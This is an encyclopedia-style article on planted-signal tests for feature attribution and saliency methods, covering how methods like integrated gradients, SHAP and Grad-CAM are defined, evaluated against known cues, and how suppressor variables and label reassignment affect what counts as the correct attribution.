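# Planted-signal datasets for testing feature attribution and saliency methods

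## What a planted-signal test is

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) by its importance to a trained model's output. For an image, the scores form a saliency map, a heatmap laid over it. Developers use these methods to find out what a model depends on, and especially to catch shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. A planted-signal test checks whether a method can do this. An experimenter inserts a cue into the data at a known place, trains a model that has to use the cue, and checks whether the high scores fall on it.

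*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a network that learns to detect cancer in X-rays. The images come from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre supplies far more of the positive cases and prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images, so the network could do well by learning either the signs of cancer or the timestamp. Anyone who suspects the timestamp can check without a saliency map, by comparing the network's predictions on the same image with and without it. But nobody can list every artifact in a dataset beforehand, so developers compute saliency maps and look through them for anything odd.

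If the map shows nothing in the top-left corner, either the network ignores the timestamp or it uses the timestamp and the method missed it. The hospital's data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ran into this problem while designing their own method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They could not think of an empirical evaluation that would separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the data.

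Picking the method that agrees with the others doesn't help much either, because the methods often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review sentence in which one method scores the word "eastwood" highest and two others score it lowest. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things.

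### What the methods compute

Write $S(x)$ for the model's score for one class and $x_1,\dots,x_d$ for the input features. The gradient method scores feature $i$ by $\partial S/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes a little. Gradient times input multiplies this by the feature's value, giving $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. For a linear model $S(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ the gradient returns the weights and gradient times input returns the terms of the sum, so a feature with a large weight and a value of zero gets a large score from one and nothing from the other. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle in such maps. It adds random noise to $N$ copies of the input, computes a map $E$ for each by some other method, and averages them:

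$$E_{\mathrm{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}E(x+g_n),\qquad g_n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Gradients have a blind spot where the output has levelled off. The example that Sundararajan and colleagues give is $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there, so at $x=2$ the gradient is zero even though $x$ is the only input there is. Their method, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline input $x'$ to stand for the absence of information (a black image, for instance), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

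$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the example now gets a score of 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property called completeness. But a pixel equal to its baseline value always scores zero, so integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black lettering a score of zero even if the model relies on it.

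Guided Backprop changes the backward pass that computes the gradient. At each ReLU, it keeps only the positive entries of the signal $R^{l+1}$ arriving from the layer above, and only where the activation $f^l$ is also positive, so it passes down $R^l=\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\,\mathbf{1}[f^l>0]\,R^{l+1}$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It starts with the output value and distributes it downwards in shares. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ sends each neuron $i$ that feeds it an amount proportional to what $i$ contributed, with $a_i$ the activation of $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the connecting weight:

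$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}.$$

The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer. Because the fraction becomes very large when the denominator is near zero, a variant called the ε-rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this rule to tissue images.

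Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works at the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$. It averages the gradient of the class score over the $Z$ positions of each map to get a weight, then takes the weighted sum and drops the negative values:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

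For the VGG network, this map has only 14 × 14 cells. When the map is stretched over a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, so thin lettering appears as a blob at best. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by the Guided Backprop map to recover the detail.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It switches off random parts of the input (patches of pixels, or words), records the output each time, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores. The fit minimises $L(f,g,\pi)+\Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the squared error between $g$ and the original model $f$, $\pi$ gives more weight to samples close to the original input, and $\Omega$ penalises the complexity of $g$.

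Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players. A feature's value is the average change in output when it joins the features already present, over all orders of joining. With $F$ the set of features and $v(T)$ the output when only the features in $T$ are present,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(|F|-|T|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big].$$

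An attribution method must define what it means for a feature to be "present" when the model always expects a full input. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, sets $v(T)$ to the model's expected output given the values of the features in $T$. Exact computation runs over every subset, so their Kernel SHAP reuses LIME's regression with a particular weighting of the samples, which they prove gives Shapley values. Kernel SHAP also commonly assumes that the features are independent.

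These definitions can disagree even on a function as simple as $\min(x_1,x_2)$. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. A fair test therefore can't require exact numbers on which reasonable definitions disagree, but it can require, as Zhou and colleagues put it, that a method not highlight features the model completely ignores and not miss the ones the model needs.

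### Substitutes for ground truth

Without a known answer, researchers have used proxies. A common one is agreement with human judgment. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, evaluated Grad-CAM partly by whether the map's highest value fell on the object that human annotators had marked. Agreement with people is evidence that an attribution is plausible, but debugging requires faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does. If a network relies on the timestamp, a faithful map should highlight the timestamp, even though a radiologist would find that absurd. A map that highlighted the tumour instead would look right to the radiologist but misrepresent the model.

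Deletion tests try to measure faithfulness directly by removing the top-scored features and measuring how far the prediction falls. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails even on an OR of two active inputs. Removing either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still on, so the test marks whichever feature was removed first as useless. Removal also produces images unlike anything in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, and the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from lost information.

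Their remedy was RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For each method, they replaced the top-scored fraction of pixels in every training and test image with the channel mean, trained five new networks on the result, and measured the accuracy. A good method should cause a steep drop in accuracy. On three photograph datasets, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking of pixels. Plain SmoothGrad didn't beat the random ranking either. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, both beat it by a wide margin.

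These 2018 results are hard to interpret, for several reasons:

- The retrained network is not the one that the method explained. If the original used feature $x_1$ and a new one reaches the same accuracy from $x_2$, ROAR rejects a correct attribution to $x_1$.
- Accuracy may hold up until every copy of a redundant signal is gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and remove pixels at several levels to look for a sudden drop.
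- The retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes.
- *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in favour of blurry maps. That could flatter SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a map explains a trained network, destroying what the network learned should change the map. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed when the weights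 became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signs of their scores were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph.

Later work partly supports these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tried, those that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. On images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both passed its modified checks. Passing does not show that a map is correct, since a map can change completely when the weights change and still highlight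 the wrong pixels both times.

### The procedure and its results

A planted-signal test supplies the known answer that these proxies lack. Details vary, but the protocols of Zhou and colleagues for images and text and of Bastings and colleagues for text follow roughly the same course:

1. Choose a cue of the kind that the method should be able to find, such as a watermark or a particular word.
2. Insert it into real data so that it predicts the label, and record where it went. If necessary, weaken the other routes to the label, for instance by randomly reassigning labels.
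3. Train a model on the altered data.
4. Confirm the model's reliance on the cue, by checking that it reaches an accuracy on held-out data that it could not reach otherwise.
5. Run the attribution method on test inputs.
6. Measure how much of the score falls on the planted region, and compare that with what a random map would get.

Step 4 is especially important because a model may not use a cue even if the cue predicts the label perfectly. The test's designer must also choose whether the right answer is the features that carry information in the data or the features that this particular model uses. Some recent benchmarks construct more of the problem artificially. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each dataset with a model that has a hand-written formula, and derives the correct scores relative to a baseline. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026)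 defines a feature's importance by intervening on the input.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If the model certainly relied on the cue but the high scores fell elsewhere, that one clear counterexample is enough to show that the method can miss what matters for this kind of cue and model. The method may still have calculated correctly. For example, the gradient may be exactly right about the effect of a tiny change to each pixel, but it is a mistake to read that effect as the pixel's importance. Before concluding that the method failed, the experimenter should check that the region where high scores are expected was drawn correctly, since a model can base a decision on the absence of a mark from the place where it would otherwise appear.

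Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A method that passes has met a necessary condition for being reliable, but only for one cue in one kind of model, and a planted watermark may be far easier to find than a faint artifact mixed up with real medical signs. A method can also pass for the wrong reason, since one that behaves like an edge detector will highlight crisp lettering whether or not the model uses it. Running the same method on a second network that ignores the mark would expose this.

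Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before interpreting the real network, the X-ray developers train a model guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the intended method highlights it. If the method misses a timestamp that the developers planted, a blank corner on the real network's map is not evidence that the network ignores the hospital's timestamp.

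## Deciding what the correct attribution is

Suppose the X-ray developers plant a timestamp that predicts cancer perfectly, but the network ignores it because the tumours are easy enough to see. Should a correct saliency map highlight the timestamp? Someone who wants to know which parts of the images carry information about cancer would say yes. They would be using the data-generating ground truth, the features that carry information about the label under the process that generated the data. Someone who wants to know why the network gave its answer would say no, because they would be using the model-reliance ground truth, the features that this particular network uses.

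Here the data contain a cue that the model ignores. A model can also depend on a feature that carries no information about the label, and much of the argument over how to grade attribution methods concerns such features.

### A useful feature with no information about the label

Let the label $Z$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $H$ be standard normal noise that has nothing to do with $Z$, and let a model see two features:

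$$X_1=Z+H,\qquad X_2=H.$$

$X_1$ is like a microphone that records a voice over a background hum, and $X_2$ is like a second microphone that records only the hum. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses this example, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others on interpreting linear models in brain imaging.

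A model given only $X_1$ does best by predicting $+1$ whenever $X_1$ is positive. It is wrong when the noise flips the sign of $X_1$, so its accuracy is $P(H>-1)=\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. A model given only $X_2$ can do no better than chance, but a model given both can compute $X_1-X_2=Z$, which is always correct. Statisticians call $X_2$ a suppressor variable, which is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature.

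The data-generating ground truth contains only $X_1$, because $X_2$ is independent of the label. The model-reliance ground truth contains both features, because the model computes $x_1-x_2$. Changing its input from $(1.5,\,0.5)$ to $(1.5,\,2.5)$, for example, changes its output from 1 to $-1$. Shuffling $X_2$ among the test examples lowers the accuracy from 100% to about 76%. This is lower than the accuracy from using $X_1$ alone, because subtracting the shuffled $X_2$ adds new noise without removing the noise already in $X_1$. An attribution method that gives $X_2$ a high score is therefore wrong under the data-generating ground truth but right under the model-reliance ground truth.

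Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. The model's output equals $Z$, so it is statistically independent of $X_2$. If the hum gets louder, both microphones record the change and the output stays the same. Changing $X_2$ affects the output only if $X_1$ is held fixed, which never happens in the process that generated the data. However, a fault in the second microphone could change $X_2$ alone. If that microphone recorded only zeros, accuracy would fall to 84%, and whoever maintains the system would want to know about this dependency beforehand.

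### The case for the data-generating ground truth

Defenders of this standard argue from how readers use attributions. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease whose prevalence depends on blood pressure but not on age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a high score on age may wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease or, knowing that it isn't, reject a model that works well. Similarly, a regulator who sees that a hiring model puts weight on sex can't tell from the weight alone whether the model is using sex to predict performance or to subtract a sex-related difference from some other feature. Subtracting that difference would make the model's output less dependent on sex.

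The 2014 paper's remedy was to distinguish a linear model's weights from its pattern. The weights $w$ in $f(x)=w^\top x$ give the recipe for extracting the signal, including whatever it takes to cancel the noise. The pattern $a$ goes in the reverse direction and describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each feature, $x=a\,f(x)+\varepsilon$. Up to a scale factor, each entry of $a$ is the covariance between that feature and the output. For the two microphones,

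$$a=\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the suppressor gets exactly zero. The weights, by contrast, can favour the suppressor by any amount. If the second microphone recorded the hum at a tenth of its volume, the best model would be $x_1-10x_2$, with ten times as much weight on the feature that is uninformative by itself.

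Wilming and his co-authors turned this idea into a criterion for attribution methods, the statistical association property. Write $e_j$ for the score of feature $X_j$ and $Y$ for the label. A method has the property if

$$e_j\ \text{indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\;X_j\not\perp Y,$$

that is, if every feature it marks as important has some statistical association with the label. The implication runs only one way. A method may leave out informative features, which makes sense because a model may not need all of them, and a method that scores everything zero passes trivially. Haufe and colleagues accordingly present the property as necessary but not sufficient.

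Most of the popular methods wrongly give the suppressor a nonzero score. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general version of the example, in which the noise in the two features can have any correlation. Whenever the correlation isn't zero, the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all make this mistake. Deletion tests do too, so they will rate a method as faithful for highlighting the suppressor. The methods that gave it zero, including the pattern, all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

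The same group had already tested the criterion on small synthetic images in 2022. Each image had 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal occupied blobs in the upper left and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right, so the upper-right blob could only serve as a suppressor. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and measured how well each method's scores separated the signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost perfect, the pattern and its two extensions to neural networks scored close to 1. LIME and permutation importance (which shuffles a feature and measures how much performance drops) levelled off at around 0.6, with SHAP and LRP in between. Permutation importance and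 LRP gave the upper-right blob much higher scores than the lower-left one, which contained only class signal and background noise.

Another result from that benchmark counts against this way of grading methods. The plain correlation between each pixel and the label scored just below the best methods, even though computing it doesn't involve a model. The two neural-network extensions of the pattern also produced maps for a single image that barely resembled the image, apparently because the overall statistics of the training data dominated the maps. So a method can do very well by the data-generating standard while revealing little about the network.

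The criterion also applies to one feature at a time. If two features are independent random signs and the label is their product, each feature alone is independent of the label. Under the criterion, neither may receive a high score, even though together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues analyzed only a linear problem and said that more complex settings would need clearer definitions of importance.

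### The case for model reliance

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the example of a bank that rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know what to change, and the answer depends on the bank's model, whether or not that model captures why people default. Changing a feature the model doesn't use will not help. Chen and colleagues think most applications of explainable AI are like this, because the goal is usually to explain the model itself.

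This seems right for debugging, because a developer who finds a suppressor in a model has found a dependency that can break. A developer who dropped $X_2$ from the microphone data because it is unrelated to the label would lose 16 percentage points of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues put their argument in terms of Shapley values, where the choice between the model and the data becomes a choice of formula. The formulas differ in how $v(T)$, the model's output with only the features in $T$ present, fills in the missing ones. Conditional Shapley values (Chen and colleagues call them observational) fill them in with values that tend to occur together with the known ones. Interventional Shapley values draw them from their overall distribution, regardless of the known ones:

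$$v_{\text{cond}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_T=x_T\big],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(T)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_T,X_{\bar T})\big],$$

where $\bar T$ is the set of missing features. If the features are independent, the two formulas agree.

If features are correlated, conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model never sees. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The conditional values still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with the model's features, while the interventional values gave it none. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its developers excluded.

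They then compared the two formulas on two tasks. For the loan task, they trained a logistic regression on records from a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This result was inevitable for a linear model, so the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The interventional value is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its mean, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when feature $i$ is reset to its mean.

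For the other task, Chen and colleagues planted a signal in real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients by simulating a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They first fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that pushes most weights to zero and so tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did at every position in the ranking. When they switched to an Elastic Net, which spreads the weight over correlated genes, interventional values did about as well as conditional values had on the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours. A biologist who wants credit spread over related genes can therefore get it by changing the model instead of the attribution method.

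Interventional values match the model-reliance ground truth reasonably well. Conditional values fail the statistical association property, so they do not match the data-generating ground truth. In one case from the microphone data, $Z=+1$ and $H=-1.5$, so $x_1=-0.5$ and $x_2=-1.5$. Here $X_1$ alone would give the wrong label.

| Method | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
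| Interventional Shapley values | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The conditional scores average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Knowing only $X_2$ leaves the expected output at 0. Knowing only $X_1$ moves it to $\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X_1=x_1]=\tanh(x_1)$, which is $-0.46$ here, and knowing both gives $z=1$. The suppressor $X_2$ therefore receives $\tfrac12\big(z-\tanh(x_1)\big)=0.73$, because it becomes informative once $X_1$ is known. Conditional values can thus give credit to features that the model ignores and to features with no association with the label, so they are an unreliable guide to either ground truth.

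The problem with interventional values is that they can depend on impossible inputs. In the microphone data $X_1-X_2$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, but the interventional calculation combines $x_1=-0.5$ with values of $X_2$ from other examples. Pairing it with $X_2=2$ gives an output of $-2.5$, which no real input could produce. This does no harm with a linear model, but a neural network may behave unpredictably on combinations that weren't in its training data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management for this reason, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every use, arguing that conditional values confuse association with causation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious issues with both, including that conditional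 values require a further model of how the features depend on one another. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between them a source of controversy and reports results for both.

### Graphs with more than one right answer

The model-reliance standard is harder to apply than the data-generating one, because an experimenter who plants a cue knows what the data contain but must separately find out how the model uses the cue. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this problem for graph neural networks, which make predictions about nodes joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule. If the network predicts the label from something other than the planted cue, an explanation that correctly identifies what the network used will score badly when compared with the cue.

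*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists synthetic data generation among the areas where evaluations of explanation methods commonly go wrong. Suppose an experimenter plants a "house" in the graph, five nodes that form a square with a triangle on top, and the network predicts the label correctly from the triangle alone. An attribution method that highlights only the triangle's three nodes correctly identifies what the network used, but gets credit for only three-fifths of the house. A method that highlights all five nodes gets a perfect score, although two of them play no part in the prediction.

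Faber and his co-authors also warned about redundant evidence, which *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes as a graph having several correct explanations when the benchmark accepts only one. Later experiments on four commonly used graph datasets found that a second rule also accounts for the labels in three of them, and that networks with different architectures learned different rules.

The code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* runs three tasks designed to leave less room for this. In the infection task, the network predicts how many steps separate a node from the nearest infected node, so the correct explanation is the path between them. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists five explanation methods in the study, on networks with accuracies between 0.81 and 1.00. A node may still have two equally short paths to an infection, so when *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025)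 reused the task, it kept only nodes with a single correct path. It also dropped nodes five or more steps away, which have no path to serve as the explanation. The 2025 paper reused another task in which some links count as evidence against a class. GNNExplainer, a widely used method, keeps the evidence for the class but doesn't distinguish evidence against it from irrelevant links. Whoever defines the correct attribution has to decide whether to include evidence against the class.

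*BAGEL* (2022) notes that comparison with human annotations has the same weakness, since the network may not use the features people pointed to. Researchers still typically start from datasets with annotated explanations, as Tortorella (2025) describes.

### Choosing the ground truth by purpose

Haufe and colleagues blame the confusion on researchers designing an algorithm first and then looking for uses, so that the algorithm ends up defining the problem it solves. They propose first asking users what they need to know, then stating that as a formal problem, and only then designing methods, analysing them mathematically and testing them on data with a known answer. They expect this to produce several definitions of correctness. A regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a doctor whether the model relies on confounded features, and a developer which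 features the model uses, in order to remove the rest. In their view, no single explanation can answer all of these questions.

That seems to conflict with their other claim, that the statistical association property is necessary for diagnosing models. The developer in their example needs a list that includes suppressors, but a method with the property would leave them out. The property is necessary for concluding that a highlighted feature is related to the label, but not for concluding that the model needs the feature.

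*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also matches the method to the question, with interventional values for debugging and conditional values for predictive importance in the observed data. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) still use association with the label as the test. They report that popular methods highlight a watermark largely because it is visible, whether or not it is informative.

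The designer of a planted-signal test can avoid part of the dispute by making the two ground truths coincide. For this, the cue must be the only thing in the input that predicts the label, and it must vary independently of everything else in the input. An opaque cue also helps, because a translucent watermark mixes with the picture underneath, and the network may use neighbouring pixels to estimate the picture and subtract it. Those pixels then act as suppressors, even though they lie outside the region the experimenter marked as correct.

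When the two ground truths differ, the choice between them should depend on what the attribution is for. Debugging a model calls for the model-reliance ground truth, which includes suppressors and excludes informative cues that the model ignores. The experimenter has to establish it before scoring any map, by changing features and observing the output. If the goal is to learn about the world, as in the search for disease genes, the data-generating ground truth is the right one, and a high score on a suppressor is an error however much the model depends on it. Deciding whether a model has learned a shortcut or treats people unfairly requires both ground truths, because the experimenter has to find out first which features the model uses and then how those features relate to the label in the data.

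## Making sure the model relies on the planted signal

Experimenters can be too quick to conclude that a model relies on the cue they planted. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then tested the network on the backgrounds alone, and it classified 97% of them correctly. They concluded that it relied on the background, so their ideal saliency map gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal.

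Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on the two together. The 97% therefore shows that the background was enough for a prediction, but not that the network ignored the animal. A map that highlights the dog may be correct even though the benchmark counts it as an error. The background also contains information about the dog, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because cutting the dog out leaves a dog-shaped hole that a network could recognise.

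### Reassigning the labels

To get the model to rely on the cue, Zhou and colleagues make everything else a poor predictor of the label. In the X-ray example, the developers would keep each image's original label (cancer or healthy) with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. They would then add the watermark according to the new label, for instance to every image whose new label is cancer.

Consider a classifier that can't see the watermark and agrees with the original labels on a fraction $q$ of the images. It matches the new label either when it was right about the original and the label stayed the same, or when it was wrong and the label flipped:

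$$\text{accuracy}=qr+(1-q)(1-r)\le\max(r,\,1-r).$$

The inequality holds because the middle expression is a weighted average of $r$ and $1-r$. With $r=0.8$, a classifier that identifies tumours perfectly reaches 80% accuracy, and one that identifies them correctly 90% of the time reaches only 74%. With $r=0.2$ the cap is again 80%, because a classifier can learn the reversed labels. With $r=0.5$ every such classifier gets 50%, however accurately it identifies tumours. A model whose expected accuracy is above the cap must be using the watermark.

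The argument requires coin flips that are independent of the images, and held-out test images, because a large network can memorise random labels for the images it trained on. With more than two classes, the experimenter sets a probability $R_{ij}$ that label $i$ becomes label $j$, and the cap is the largest of these probabilities.

The experimenter also has to decide which pixels count as the cue. Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of a manipulation $m_l$ as the features that it changes, and the joint effective region as the union over all the manipulations in the dataset:

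$$\phi_l(x)=\{i:[m_l(x)]_i\neq x_i\},\qquad \phi_\cup(x)=\bigcup_l\phi_l(x).$$

The union of the effective regions matters because a model can use the absence of a cue. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network could learn to classify an image as negative whenever its top edge is empty. The correct map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, which is outside the effective region of the bottom watermark but inside the joint region. If a watermark can appear anywhere in a rectangle, Zhou and colleagues count the whole rectangle as its effective region.

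### Luck on a finite test set

A model that ignores the cue can still beat the cap by chance. The probability that it gets at least $k$ of $N$ test images right is at most

$$\sum_{n=k}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n},\qquad p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

Zhou and colleagues' experiments on bird photographs used 100 test images of each of two species, so $N=200$. If $r=0.8$, a model that ignored the cue but classified the original content perfectly would get 160 images right on average, and would get 170 (85%) or more with a probability of about 0.043. A score of 170 is therefore weak evidence of reliance, especially if the experimenter trains many models and keeps the best. If $r=0.5$, the probability that such a model gets 190 (95%) or more is about $1.5\times10^{-44}$. A larger test set also makes the evidence stronger. With $r=0.8$ and 2,000 images, the probability that such a model reaches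 85% is below one in a hundred million.

Even at $r=0.5$, where only the cue predicts the label, training doesn't always succeed. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way and scored saliency maps only for the 70 that reached an accuracy above 95%.

### What high accuracy leaves open

High accuracy shows that the model uses the cue, but not how much of the cue it uses. Zhou and colleagues' watermark consists of "IMG" and four random digits, and a network might detect it from a single letter. A faithful map would then cover only a small part of the region. A test can therefore reasonably penalise scores outside the region, but not require scores to fill it.

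Pixels around the cue may matter too. One of the manipulations that Zhou and colleagues use dims the centre of a photograph. A network might compare the centre with the edges to tell a dimmed photograph from one that was already dark, and the edge pixels would then be suppressors. This may be an exception to their claim that features outside the joint effective region "absolutely cannot contribute to the high performance".

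If $r$ is above 0.5, the model can also use the original content, and there is no longer a single correct share for the cue. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to work out a range. Let $M$ be the manipulated features, $O$ the original ones, and $a(\cdot)$ the accuracy available from a group of features. The value of the cue is

$$v(M)=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\big].$$

For a perfect classifier on balanced classes, $a(\varnothing)=0.5$, $a(M)=a(M\cup O)=1$ and $a(O)\le r$. The two groups' values add up to 0.5, so the cue's share is at least $1.5-r$. At $r=0.8$, the cue should get between 70% and 100% of the credit.

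However, this range only partly reflects the model. Zhou and colleagues set $a(M)=1$ because the cue identifies the label in the data, whether or not the model uses it. At $r=1$, the watermark would still have to receive half the credit even if a perfect classifier ignored it. This may be a sensible way to describe the information in the data, but it can't serve as ground truth for what the model relies on. The ground truth is much clearer at $r=0.5$.

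### Behavioural checks

Reassigning every label at $r=0.5$ stops the model from learning the original task. Bastings and colleagues keep the original texts and labels and add 20% more examples. Each added example is a real text with shortcut words inserted, and its label depends only on those words. This is equivalent to $r=0.5$ for the added texts, but the model still has to learn sentiment or toxicity from the original ones.

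They then compare two models of the same architecture, one trained with the additions and one without, on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, the shortcut models averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, and none scored below 99.7%. The ordinary models all scored 50%. They could not predict the label from the rest of the text, so the shortcut models' accuracy must come from the inserted words. Learning the shortcut reduced accuracy on the original task by an average of at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset.

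This doesn't show that the shortcut model uses every inserted word. In one kind of shortcut, an indicator word determines the label only if a second, "context" word is also present. The context word appears in every text in the synthetic test set, so a model that ignored it could still score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discourage the model from ignoring it by inserting one of the two words into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. An experimenter would need test texts with the indicator word but not the context word to check that this worked.

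Another check pits the cue against the rest of the input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious score for this purpose. Write $f(x)$ for the predicted class, $j$ for the class that the cue indicates, and $x\oplus c$ for the image with cue $c$ added. The score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}=P\big[f(x\oplus c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big].$$

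One of their tasks is to sort hand X-rays into five stages of skeletal development, and in the altered training set a hospital tag marks the pre-puberty class. To compute the score, they take images without the tag that the model puts in another class, paste the tag on, and measure the fraction that switch to pre-puberty. They call a model "spurious" if its score is above 0.85 for one of the planted cues, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for every class and all three cues (a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background). They use the two groups to study whether people can find a cue they haven't been told about.

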